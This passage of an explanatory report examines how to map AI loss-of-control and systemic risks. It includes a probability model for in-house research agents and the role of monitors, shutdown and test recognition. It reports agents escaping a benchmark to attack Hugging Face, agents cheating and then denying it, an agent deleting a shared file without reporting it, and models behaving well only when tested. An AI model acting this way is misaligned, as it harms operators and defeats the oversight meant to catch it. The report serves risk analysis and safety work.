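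The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models defines loss of control more broadly, as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, point out that a model that cheats on a test might already meet this definition. A coding system that wiped a company's production database after users had told it to change nothing might also meet it. Neither case would meet the Safety Report's definition, because people regained control easily.

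Stix and colleagues propose grading such events. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. They distinguish three degrees:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
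- Strict loss of control is as severe and permanent as possible, as in human extinction.

The boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control is an economic loss of about $1.4 billion. The team took this figure from a 2011 US government assessment of national threats and adjusted it for inflation. They score losses on a logarithmic scale from 0 ($1) to 100 ($550 trillion), so each tenfold increase in loss adds about 7 points. The boundary falls at 62, and a $5 billion power failure would score 66.

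The team used the same cost estimate for both axes, so their graph ranks scenarios by cost alone. An agent that destroyed $2 billion worth of data in a minute and then stopped would land in the same place as one that did $2 billion of damage over a year while engineers tried to shut it down, even though the second is a much better example of lost control.

Their survey of 130 works is more useful for mapping risks. They found 40 scenarios of loss of control, but only 12 were detailed enough for a cost estimate. The cheapest of the 12 would cost about $30 billion, and four ended in extinction. All 12 are much larger events than deviations, the category into which all public incidents so far seem to fall.

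Experimenters need a definition they can check automatically. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) defines a control failure as an action by an agent that its operator hasn't authorized and that changes something outside the agent without being interrupted. Bad intentions and attempts blocked by a safeguard don't count. This definition makes results easy to audit, but developers should still record blocked attempts, since they are evidence of what the agent would do if the safeguard were weaker.

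### Why the usual entries fit badly

Most of Map assumes that harm comes from somebody using a system, whether well, carelessly or maliciously. AI 800-1 doesn't depend on an intended purpose, but its threat profiles start with a human attacker whose skills and resources a developer can describe. For loss of control, the profile would have to describe the model itself. The Singapore Consensus divides this task into assessing capabilities (whether the system could undermine human control) and propensities (how often it would, and why).

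A model's propensities are harder to assess than its capabilities. Investigators know a fair amount about why people commit violence, but a model's tendencies come from training, and its developer may be unaware of some of them. The model's own answers are poor evidence because, if it has a bad tendency, its answers might not reveal it.

Map 5.1 has the same gap here as for weapons, because no loss of control has yet caused a catastrophe, so there is no base rate. For weapons, though, the developer could at least run a laboratory trial of one stage with human volunteers.

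### A research agent inside a developer

The entries are easier to write if the developer maps one deployment instead of the model in general. A hypothetical company runs 400 copies of an unreleased model as research agents. Sixty researchers give them tasks such as finding a faster way to train models, and each agent writes code, runs experiments on the company's computers and reports the results. Together the agents complete a million tasks a year.

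Stix and colleagues suggest recording three things about such a system: its deployment context, its affordances and its permissions. An affordance is something the environment makes possible, such as an internet connection. A permission is an authorization to use it, perhaps only for approved sites. The team concentrates on these external factors because researchers still understand little about how a model's capabilities and propensities contribute to loss of control. The company might write:

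| Entry | What context supplies | What needs evidence about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and setting (Map 1.1) | Faster training experiments for 60 researchers, on one cluster of computers | Whether agents do the task as the researchers meant it |
| Permissions | Agents may edit their own copy of the code and use up to 64 chips; a person must approve changes to shared code | Whether agents respect limits that nothing enforces, and whether they could talk people into approving bad changes |
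| Access | Agents can read research code and load the weights of older models; they have no route to the internet | Whether agents could find a way around these barriers |
| Who could stop it (Map 3.5) | The engineer on call can end any job within ten minutes; a second model monitors the agents' actions | Whether agents could hide their actions or keep copies running |
| Impacts (Map 5.1) | Lost work, stolen weights, or hidden flaws in the next model | How likely each one is |

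The first entry is as easy to fill in as it was for the hospital group's résumé software, because the company knows exactly who gives the agents work and where they run. The company should also mark the setting as high-stakes, since Stix and colleagues list AI research and development alongside critical infrastructure and military uses.

For each affordance, the same team would have the company ask whether the task requires it and what else it would let the agents do. If the agents need the weights of older models for one kind of experiment, for example, the company could give access for those experiments only.

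Someone also has to check the context column. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be offline during a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Faisal, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, 2026). At first, people believed one or two agents were responsible. METR, a research organization that evaluates dangerous AI capabilities, investigated and put the number at roughly 700 over six days (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). About 1,200 agents had also exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board.

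Someone could have recorded "no route to the internet" for those agents in good faith, and the entry would have been wrong. The hypothetical company should therefore record who last tried to break through the barrier, and how. Its ten-minute shutdown is also of little use until the company knows how long people would take to notice a problem.

### From a bad disposition to serious harm

A risk scenario for the research agents could have six steps:

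1. Training leaves the model with a tendency to put a high score, or some other goal, ahead of its instructions.
2. A task gives an agent an opportunity to act on that tendency, for instance because someone has left a password in a file.
3. The agent takes the opportunity.
4. Access controls fail to block it.
5. The monitor misses it, or nobody reads the alert.
6. People don't undo the damage in time. By then the agent may have copied the weights somewhere else, or put a hidden flaw into the next model.

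Suppose that 1 task in 100 offers such an opportunity and that an agent takes 1 in 1,000 of them. Suppose also that the access controls, the monitor and the human response each fail one time in ten. (All these numbers are invented.) The expected number of serious incidents a year is

1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

or about one a century.

The company can count its tasks and search a sample of them for opportunities. It can pay people to attack the access controls, and it can time the human response in drills. It needs evidence about the model to estimate how often agents take opportunities and part of the monitor's failure rate.

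Improving the context in which agents work can partly make up for missing evidence about the model. If the company cleaned up its files so that only 1 task in 1,000 offered an opportunity, the estimate would fall tenfold, just as it would if someone showed that the agents were ten times more trustworthy, which is much harder to do.

*The Missing Boundary* supports this approach. According to *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026), the experiment tested every combination of pressure to reach a goal, weakened constraints, and an unsafe opportunity over 1,800 runs. Unauthorized effects appeared only when weakened constraints coincided with an opportunity the agent could act on, and they disappeared once the experimenters restored the constraint. This result is more encouraging for agents that can't remove a constraint themselves than for agents like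 the ones that escaped in July.

Multiplying the steps' probabilities also assumes that the steps fail independently. If an agent made an attempt only when it could tell that the monitor was off, the monitor would miss every attempt instead of one in ten, and the same number of attempts would lead to a serious incident about once a decade. A monitor built on the same model as the agents could have a similar problem if it shared their blind spots.

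AI agents may not behave independently of each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% of agents cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still did. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

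The habit also carried over to new work. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with no record of earlier attempts, compared with 32% of agents that had seen only an empty record.

With the invented numbers, the research agents would make ten attempts a year. If the behavior spreads between agents, those attempts might all come in one afternoon, and an engineer who can handle one misbehaving agent might not be able to handle dozens.

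### How often agents break the rules

Most public evidence on the third step comes from tests for cheating. NIST explains that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, can lead it to solutions its developers did not intend. Gray Swan, a security company, lists its test for this behavior under loss of control in *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety results launched in December 2026.

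The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and each variant is repeated five times. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. Gray Swan has tested 20 models and keeps the scenarios private so they stay out of training data. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored lowest at 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%. Faisal gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

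An agent assigned to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. The agent wasn't trying to escape anyone's control, but a company planning to give 400 agents access to its research code would want to know about this tendency first.

These rates are useful because they come from ordinary work in which the agent had a chance to cheat, which is roughly the situation in the third step. But it would be wrong to substitute 4.1% directly for 1 in 1,000 in the calculation, because that assumes an agent that games a scoring system would also use a stolen password. The substitution would raise the estimate from one serious incident a century to one every two and a half years. The rate needs some correction, but nobody knows how much.

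Cheating rates also change quickly between models. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, more than three times the rate of Opus 5.5. AI 800-1's method of using an earlier model as a proxy would have greatly overestimated the rate for Opus 5.5, and it could easily underestimate the rate for the next model. The estimate for Opus 5.5 is itself imprecise, with an interval of 1.2% to 7.8%.

Instructions also affect how much models cheat. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes a study in which the security company Dreadnode gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions, running each combination once (1,518 runs). Stricter instructions reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still cheated under the harshest wording, which threatened automatic failure, and four models cheated more when told not to cheat.

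Cheating also shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the computers that ran the test. This is more worrying for loss of control because an agent that probes the infrastructure around it is testing the barriers meant to contain it, which goes beyond breaking a rule by looking up an answer.

Kouremetis notes that NIST found cheating in only 0.3% of logs in an earlier audit of a hacking benchmark. The hundredfold difference between studies suggests that the results depend heavily on the choice of models, tasks and definition of cheating. A developer should check how closely a test resembles its own deployment before copying any of these numbers into its map.

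The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) counts an action as cheating if it is out of scope or against the rules and serves as a shortcut to the goal. The term doesn't necessarily imply an intent to deceive. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five frontier models AISI tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked. The denials matter for the last step of the scenario, because an engineer investigating an incident can't rely on the agent's account. Scientific American reported in *AI agents went rogue again* that AISI has also seen agents based on Anthropic and OpenAI models take unauthorized actions online during a safety evaluation.

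Reports from ordinary users show the variety of ways agents misbehave, but not how often they do. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified reports of misbehaving agents, which a language model sorted by type and severity. It rated 121 of them severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm, and about four-fifths negligible or minor. Nobody knows how many tasks the reports came from. Agents would be quite safe if the 121 severe cases came from a billion tasks, but few companies would want to use them if the cases came from 100,000.

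### Whether anyone would notice

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects cases in which agents overstepped their instructions or deceived people. In 25 cases the agent did both, and in five it took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case if someone had applied it.

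A few incidents came close to what an agent would need to set up a minimal rogue deployment, in which agents run without their developer's permission. METR judged that sustaining one against a high-priority effort to shut it down was well beyond the abilities it had observed, which is the most reassuring evidence about the sixth step. But some of the incidents came from METR's own capability tests, so the collection isn't a random sample of what agents do at work.

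The reassurance also depends on monitoring continuing to work. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* draws on 25 expert interviews to examine how well oversight would hold up as models improve and how it could get worse. The hypothetical company can't assume that a failure rate measured on last year's model applies to this year's.

AISI describes oversight as audits before deployment, monitoring during use, and investigation after an incident. A company could list each separately in its risk map, because monitoring an agent's actions can't make up for an audit that missed a bad tendency if the agent can make its actions look innocent.

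### What a clean test record can prove

Suppose the company gives its model *n* independent opportunities to misbehave and it never does. If the true rate of misbehavior is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. That value is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

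After 3,000 trials without a failure, the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, the figure in the example. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. One failure in 30,000 trials would raise the bound to about 1 in 6,300, and the company would need many more trials to bring it back down to 1 in 10,000. It would also have to repeat the trials for each new model.

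Gray Swan's design shows how far most tests are from such numbers. It runs 25 scenarios five times each, and a model that never cheated in those 125 runs could still have a cheating rate of up to 2.4%. That bound is too low, because repeated runs of the same scenario aren't independent. If a model behaved identically in all five runs of each scenario, the test would contain only 25 independent trials, and the bound would be about 11%.

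The problem is worse if a model behaves differently when tested. According to Fattahi, one of the Safety Report's findings is that models are learning to tell safety tests from real use. Suppose a model misbehaves at 1 in 100 real opportunities, recognizes 99% of tests, and always behaves well when it recognizes one. Only about 30 of 3,000 trials would be informative, and there would be a 74% chance of seeing no failures. If the company saw none, it would announce an upper bound of 1 in 1,000, when the true rate was ten times as high.

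The trials aren't independent in this case because they share a cause, the model's recognition that it is being tested. If it recognized every test, the company would learn no more about real use from 30,000 clean results than from one.

Real work can provide some of the missing evidence. Each year the 400 agents have 10,000 opportunities to misbehave, and each is a trial with no sign that it is a test. If the company audited all 10,000 and found no misbehavior, the bound would be 3 in 10,000. But the audit would miss any misbehavior the auditors couldn't see, and the company would be exposed to the risk while measuring it.

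### Developers' risk reports and METR's reviews

Since nobody can measure the whole chain, Anthropic argues for an overall judgment of risk in published reports, and METR reviews the argument. In its first report, a pilot from summer 2025, Anthropic considered whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. It judged the risk very low but not negligible, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts.

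METR did the same for a report on Claude Opus 4.6. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places. The review covered two versions of the report, from 11 February and 3 March, and METR expected Anthropic to update the public text to match the later one.

Another review was much less favorable. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development in any field was very low. METR, which had access to non-public material, concluded in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report didn't adequately support this claim. METR didn't claim that the risk was high, but Anthropic would need a better argument before others had reason to rely on its conclusion.

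In August, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low, but noted that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's 186-page report also revealed a lot that the company didn't have to disclose. He found some of it alarming but thought the report was moderately good news overall, assuming Anthropic hadn't left out the worst.

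Anthropic's models now do a large amount of the company's own work. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) quotes the company saying that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production codebases. In the calculation for the research agents, more tasks mean more opportunities for loss of control, so the risk can grow even if the model's behavior doesn't change.

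The reports formally satisfy Map 5.1, since NIST allows verbal scales. But "low" isn't a probability, so an outsider can't tell whether the move from "very low" to "low" meant the risk had doubled or grown a hundredfold. METR's reviews are valuable mainly because the reviewers can see material the public can't.

### Whether the risk is too speculative to map

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that many people in AI policy regard loss of control as speculative and close to science fiction, a view it disputes. NIST left speculative risks out of its profile for a similar reason. The skeptics are right to doubt the numbers, because "one serious incident a century" looks like a measurement when half the terms behind it were guesses, and a company that wanted to go ahead could choose guesses that justified doing so. No one has observed the last step toward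 a full loss of control, and the Singapore Consensus accepts that current systems can't cause one.

The context for mapping loss-of-control risk already exists, because developers now run agents on their own research, with known permissions, on known computers and under named supervisors. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* presents a pilot assessment of such agents, carried out in those months with the participation of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The assessment looked specifically at the risk of rogue deployments inside these companies. Someone who doubts every probability in the research-agent example can still ask whether agents can read the model weights and who receives an alert overnight.

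The reply works well for deviations, and fairly well for a bounded loss of control that starts inside a developer. A company that found a stray password or an unmonitored agent would have reason to fix it whatever the odds of catastrophe. The reply works poorly for strict loss of control, because no list of permissions can show whether humanity could recover from an unprecedented event.

Mapping one deployment also misses losses of control that don't start with a disobedient agent. The Singapore Consensus warns that people could deliberately release a highly autonomous system. Monitoring inside the developer would not help in that case. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, because AI disrupts their ability to influence the world. For example, the 400 research agents could stay within their permissions for years while the company's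 60 researchers gradually lost the ability to check the agents' work.

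## Systemic harms from many deployments

Some harms from AI appear only when many organizations use similar systems, so no organization can find them by studying its own system alone. The Map function is poorly suited to identifying these harms because most of its entries describe one system in one setting.

Systemic harm comes from many deployments or institutions interacting, and it is harder to map than harm that is merely large. Suppose 100 employers adopt the repaired résumé tool from the hospital example, which forwards 29% of men and 26% of women, and each employer has 1,000 female applicants a year. About 3,000 fewer applications from women will reach a recruiter each year than if women were forwarded at the men's rate. Adding up the employers' maps gives that total, but it doesn't show whether the loss is spread over many women or falls on the same few at every employer. A woman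 overlooked by one employer can apply elsewhere, but if all 100 overlook her, she may not find clerical work at all, even though each employer's records contain only one ordinary rejection.

### A thousand organizations and one model

Suppose 1,000 organizations each have a 1% chance a year of an AI failure bad enough to stop their work. If the failures are independent, about 10 organizations fail in a typical year, and more than 25 fail only about once in 64,000 years. If all 1,000 depend on a single model with a 1% chance of failing each year, the average is still 10 a year, but all 1,000 fail together about once a century and none fail in the other years.

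Each organization's own risk map is identical in both cases. It gives a likelihood of 1% and the same estimated cost.

A market split evenly among four models falls in between, provided the models fail independently:

| Arrangement | Average failures a year | Chance of a year with none | A bad year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 independent systems | 10 | 0.004% | About 25 organizations fail |
| Four models, 250 users each | 10 | 96% | At least 250 fail, about once in 25 years |
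| One model | 10 | 99% | All 1,000 fail, about once in 100 years |

The average number of failures doesn't reflect the difference in risk because simultaneous failures usually cost more. When one clinic's booking system stops working, patients can go to another clinic. Suppose an isolated failure costs $1 million, but each failure costs $10 million when all the systems fail at once. With an average of ten failures a year, the expected annual loss is $10 million with independent systems and $100 million with a shared model.

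Incident records would be misleading too. Over ten years, the independent organizations would report about 100 failures, while those sharing a model would have a 90% chance of reporting none. Anyone comparing the two records would probably conclude that the shared model was safer.

Sharing a model can still be the better choice. A large developer may find and fix faults that 1,000 separate technical teams would miss. If that cut the shared model's failure rate to 0.1%, its expected loss would fall to $10 million, the same as for the independent systems. The organizations would still have to choose between regular small failures and a very rare disaster.

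### A taxonomy of systemic risks

Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) reviewed the academic literature on such harms in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. They found 1,781 documents in three databases, or 1,452 after removing duplicates. Three researchers independently screened these, checked 112 of them more closely and kept 86. From those 86, they compiled 13 categories and 50 sources of risk.

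The categories include discrimination, democracy, the economy, information, power, control and warfare. The team used the EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which centers on large-scale effects. They note that in finance, the term usually means that interconnected failures could collapse a whole system. Their list therefore mixes large-scale harms with harms that come from interaction. For example, a chemical attack by one person using one model would belong under warfare.

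The 50 sources are more useful for filling in a map because several describe a link between deployments. These include algorithmic monoculture (many organizations relying on the same few models), dependence on particular providers, connections that let a fault spread from one system to another, and harm from interacting components when nobody can tell which component caused it. An organization could turn each of these into a question about its own system.

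The taxonomy doesn't help estimate how likely each risk is. Uuk and colleagues based this version on a rapid review, many of the documents were not peer-reviewed, and they deliberately didn't judge whether any risk was plausible. A risk's presence on the list is mainly evidence that academics discuss it.

### Whether different models make different mistakes

An organization can protect itself against an outage by keeping a second model from another supplier. The second model is less helpful against wrong answers if both models tend to make the same mistakes.

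In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. They compared pairs of models using the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Helm, a public leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions from a HuggingFace leaderboard.

When both models in a pair got a question wrong on Helm, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On HuggingFace, where most questions had more options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. One pair on Helm, from Google and the company Writer, agreed on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two models. A company using both would list two suppliers in its risk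 map even though it was relying on something close to a single model.

In the Helm data, two models from the same company agreed only about 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies, after allowing for accuracy. Accuracy had a much larger effect. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two average models. Organizations mostly want accurate models, so the best available pair may also be the most likely to share mistakes.

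These numbers cover only cases in which both models failed, so they don't show how often two models fail together. Some of the agreement may also be harmless. If an answer key contains an error, two good models will both be marked wrong for giving the right answer. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to correct than others, which could lead accurate models to choose the same ones. The models tested are older than today's, but if the link with accuracy has held, newer models may be even more alike.

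The team then simulated a job market using real résumés and job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms choosing at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all the firms used the same model and job description, 75% would get none, because every firm would interview the same quarter.

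Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, and rejecting them would not be unfair. In a second simulation, where each firm could hire one person and each person could take one job, successful applicants tended to get jobs they liked better when firms shared a single model, because the top-ranked applicants had several offers to choose from. Firms did worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model. They did best when each used one of the latest models, even though those models made more similar judgments than randomly selected ones would. Whether shared models do harm therefore depends partly on whose interests count and on how easily firms can move on to the next applicant.

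### Common models in finance

Financial supervisors already watch for failures that spread between firms, so finance is a good place to look for information that individual organizations lack. The Bank of England warned in its April 2025 *Financial Stability in Focus* that shared weaknesses in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks and misprice credit.

Suppose 40 banks use the same model, which underestimates how many restaurants will default. Each bank has lent $10 billion, including $200 million to restaurants, and estimates that it would lose $40 million if the model were wrong. It considers that loss tolerable because it is only 0.4% of its lending. But when defaults rise, all 40 banks stop lending to restaurants at once. Healthy restaurants can't renew their loans and default as well, so each bank loses more than the $40 million it estimated when it mapped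 the risk.

Markets can become unstable even if no model makes a mistake. When bad news arrives, many trading agents may each sensibly decide to sell. Their sales push the price down, which gives other agents a reason to sell too. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee examined how several agents responding to similar information could affect markets, and warned of greater volatility.

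Many financial firms appear to rely on the same AI suppliers. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, 76% of industry respondents used OpenAI's models, 57% Google's and 35% Anthropic's. These shares total 168%, so many firms use more than one supplier and might be able to switch during an outage. But the shares don't show which model firms use for important decisions or whether they have ever practiced switching.

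In the Cambridge survey, 48% of regulators used OpenAI's models. Using these models to check banks' work could weaken supervision. When Kim and colleagues had one model grade others, it overrated those less accurate than itself because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one.

UK financial firms have been relying more on outside suppliers for AI. According to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, third parties supplied 33% of these firms' AI uses in 2024, up from 17% in 2022. The three largest suppliers of models accounted for 44% of those that firms named, up from 18%. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports a more recent survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. The 53% covers only the systems that matter most to firms,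 so it isn't directly comparable with the 33% for 2024.

The FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) reports that only a few of the authorities surveyed across 19 jurisdictions collected data on AI-related market correlations. The FSB had no direct measure to offer, such as a test of how models interact under stress, so it suggested substitutes, including a count of the firms that use each popular pre-trained model. This count would distinguish the two scenarios in the thousand-organization example, but no bank can produce it alone.

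There is still little evidence of actual harm. The FSB found few signs that AI-driven correlations had affected markets, though it cited research linking ChatGPT outages to changes in trading volume, price volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices. This suggests that enough traders relied on one service for its outages to affect trading, but not that the service had made markets less stable.

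In April 2026, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told Parliament's Treasury Committee that firms had not yet adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that would present systemic risk, but that the risks could grow rapidly (Breeden, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, 2026). By November, the Bank judged in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that more sophisticated agents and open-weight models were helping to deepen connections across the financial system through common technologies and providers. It warned of this exposure but reported no damage, and it still described the UK system as resilient.

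The Bank of England is working with foreign counterparts to simulate the conditions under which trading agents might herd. The simulations could eventually provide some of the evidence that the FSB lacked. UK law also lets the Treasury designate a supplier as critical to the financial system, which brings the supplier under direct oversight. Breeden confirmed in April that the Treasury had not designated any suppliers. The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, complained that the powers were "sitting unused", but a minister expected the first decisions before the end of the year (Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026)).

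Much of the new guidance still addresses firms one at a time. In June 2026 the FSB proposed 12 good practices, which its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes as a reference mainly for boards and senior managers. A well-run board can improve its own bank's controls, but it would need someone else to tell it how many competitors use the same model.

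### Slow harms in which nothing fails

Unlike a shared outage, damage to the information people rely on can build up without any event that an organization would report. Uuk and colleagues cite research finding that AI-made fake content lowers trust in general, which could harm society even if no fake directly hurts anyone. Errors shared across models could add to the problem. A reader who checks one model's answer against another's will feel more confident when they agree, but agreement is weaker evidence if the models tend to make the same mistakes.

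Power can also become concentrated without a malfunction. The FSB notes that some technology companies sell chips, cloud services and models together, which makes it harder for customers to leave. Such a supplier could raise prices or change terms for thousands of organizations at once. Each customer might map this as a modest commercial risk, although the supplier would have far more influence over a whole sector than over any one customer.

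*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) considers how such problems could combine. Its "accumulative" hypothesis is that smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until an event it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse. Most discussion of existential risk instead concerns a "decisive" event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Personalized propaganda has polluted public debate, criminals break into networks of household devices, and governments watch their citizens closely. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to solve, since people who don't trust the news or their government are less likely to cooperate in an economic crisis. The scenario is a thought experiment with no assigned probability.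 It also doesn't identify the point at which society becomes too fragile, so a developer couldn't use it to judge how close the danger is.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a path that doesn't need a final shock. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people reasonably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions depend on human work. A government funded by income tax needs productive citizens, and even a dictator needs soldiers who will follow orders. If AI takes over the work, institutions lose that reason to look after people.

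The team compares this with countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits might be similar. Paying everyone an income from those taxes would relieve poverty, but people would then rely for their income on a government that no longer depended on them.

Competition would drive the process, because a company or country that kept people in charge could fall behind one that didn't. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this could happen even if every AI system did exactly what it was asked, so testing each system for disobedience would not detect it.

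Both accounts depend on AI continuing to improve and spread. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes them for assuming uninterrupted technical progress while people lose their power. This criticism seems stronger against a scenario of social breakdown, since a society in crisis might struggle to keep building data centers and chip factories. It is weaker against what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, a milder scenario in which the economy grows quickly and people may live comfortably but have less and less say. However, people would still have money and votes for some time, and might use them to change course. Kulveit and colleagues answer that pressure in one area spreads to others, as when companies use their profits to influence regulation, but it is unclear how strong that effect would be.

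### What Map offers, and who can see the rest

The NIST framework doesn't exclude systemic harms, since its harm groups include ecosystems and the Generative AI Profile covers homogenization. A bank that uses a frontier model for credit decisions therefore has good reason to include them when it maps its risks.

The entries on third-party components (Map 4) are the most practical place to start. The bank can record its supplier, its backup and how long it takes to switch. It should also check whether both models run on the same cloud service, since the top three cloud providers serve more than 80% of the industry in the Cambridge Judge Business School survey. The bank could test whether the backup makes different mistakes by running both models on a few thousand old loan applications with known outcomes.

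Under **Map 5.1**, the bank could estimate its losses twice, once for a failure at that bank alone and once for a simultaneous failure at every bank using the model. The Berkeley profile's factor for simultaneous failures lends some support to this approach. The second estimate would be rough, but it might lead the bank to keep a manual process it would otherwise scrap.

Under **Map 5.2**, an organization should keep in regular contact with the people its system affects. A bank that speaks only to its own rejected applicants will hear about individual refusals, so it should also talk to groups such as debt charities and small-business associations, which are more likely to know people whom several banks have turned down.

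The bank still can't count the other users of its model. The developer can count some of them because it knows its own customers. It could tell a regulator how many banks use each model, and warn the regulator when a large part of the sector depends on a version it plans to retire. But according to the FSB, surveys of financial firms generally leave out the AI suppliers. A developer's count would also be incomplete, because it would leave out competitors' customers and people running downloaded weights, and may miss banks that buy the model through a software company.

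Regulators can require many firms to report and then combine their answers, though most of the reporting in the FSB's survey was voluntary. They usually rely on each firm to judge which AI uses are critical, and countries define AI differently. A sector regulator also sees only its own sector, so if banks, hospitals and power companies all depended on one model, three regulators might each consider the dependence manageable.

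Incident databases cross those boundaries but are better at recording events than connections. *Bank of England Warns of Financial Stability Risks* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor, describes a warning about debt and high share prices among AI companies and notes that no harm had yet occurred. Such an entry is useful for following public concern, but it doesn't show who depends on which model. A database would help more if organizations reported small faults and named the underlying model. Twenty firms might each dismiss an odd error, but someone reading all their reports could see that the errors had the same cause.

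None of these groups is well placed to notice a gradual loss of human influence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy separately from those of labor and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. National statistics offices could probably collect some of this data, though companies might disagree about whether an AI system made a decision that a manager approved after a very brief review.

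### Whether these harms are too diffuse to assign to a model

A developer could accept that systemic harms are real and still object to mapping them for its own model. If public trust declines, thousands of products, publishers and politicians will have contributed, and nobody could calculate one model's share. If the developer withdrew its model, customers would switch to a competitor. An entry saying that the model "may weaken democratic institutions" would be true of every other model too and wouldn't help anyone decide whether to release this one.

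Kasirzadeh compares accumulating AI risks with greenhouse gases, which do serious damage although each emission seems minor. The comparison explains well how a diffuse harm can be serious, but it is less helpful for dividing up responsibility. A ton of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whoever emits it, so a company's share is fairly easy to work out. Lost trust can't be measured in a comparable unit, and the same model might weaken trust in one setting and strengthen it in another.

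The objection is much weaker for shared dependence. If 600 of the 1,000 organizations use one model, that is a measurable fact about the model, and its developer can reduce the danger. It could send each update to 60 customers first and wait a week before sending it to the rest, so a faulty update would stop 60 organizations instead of 600. The argument that customers would only go elsewhere also fails here, because moving to several other suppliers would reduce the concentration.

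Developers have a better case for limiting their own responsibility when the risk is gradual disempowerment. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as having no single agent and no single defining event. Much of the work of managing it would have to happen downstream, in how society adopts AI and meets people's basic needs. Uuk and colleagues, however, think AI providers should be responsible for potential costs to society, not only for identifying risks.

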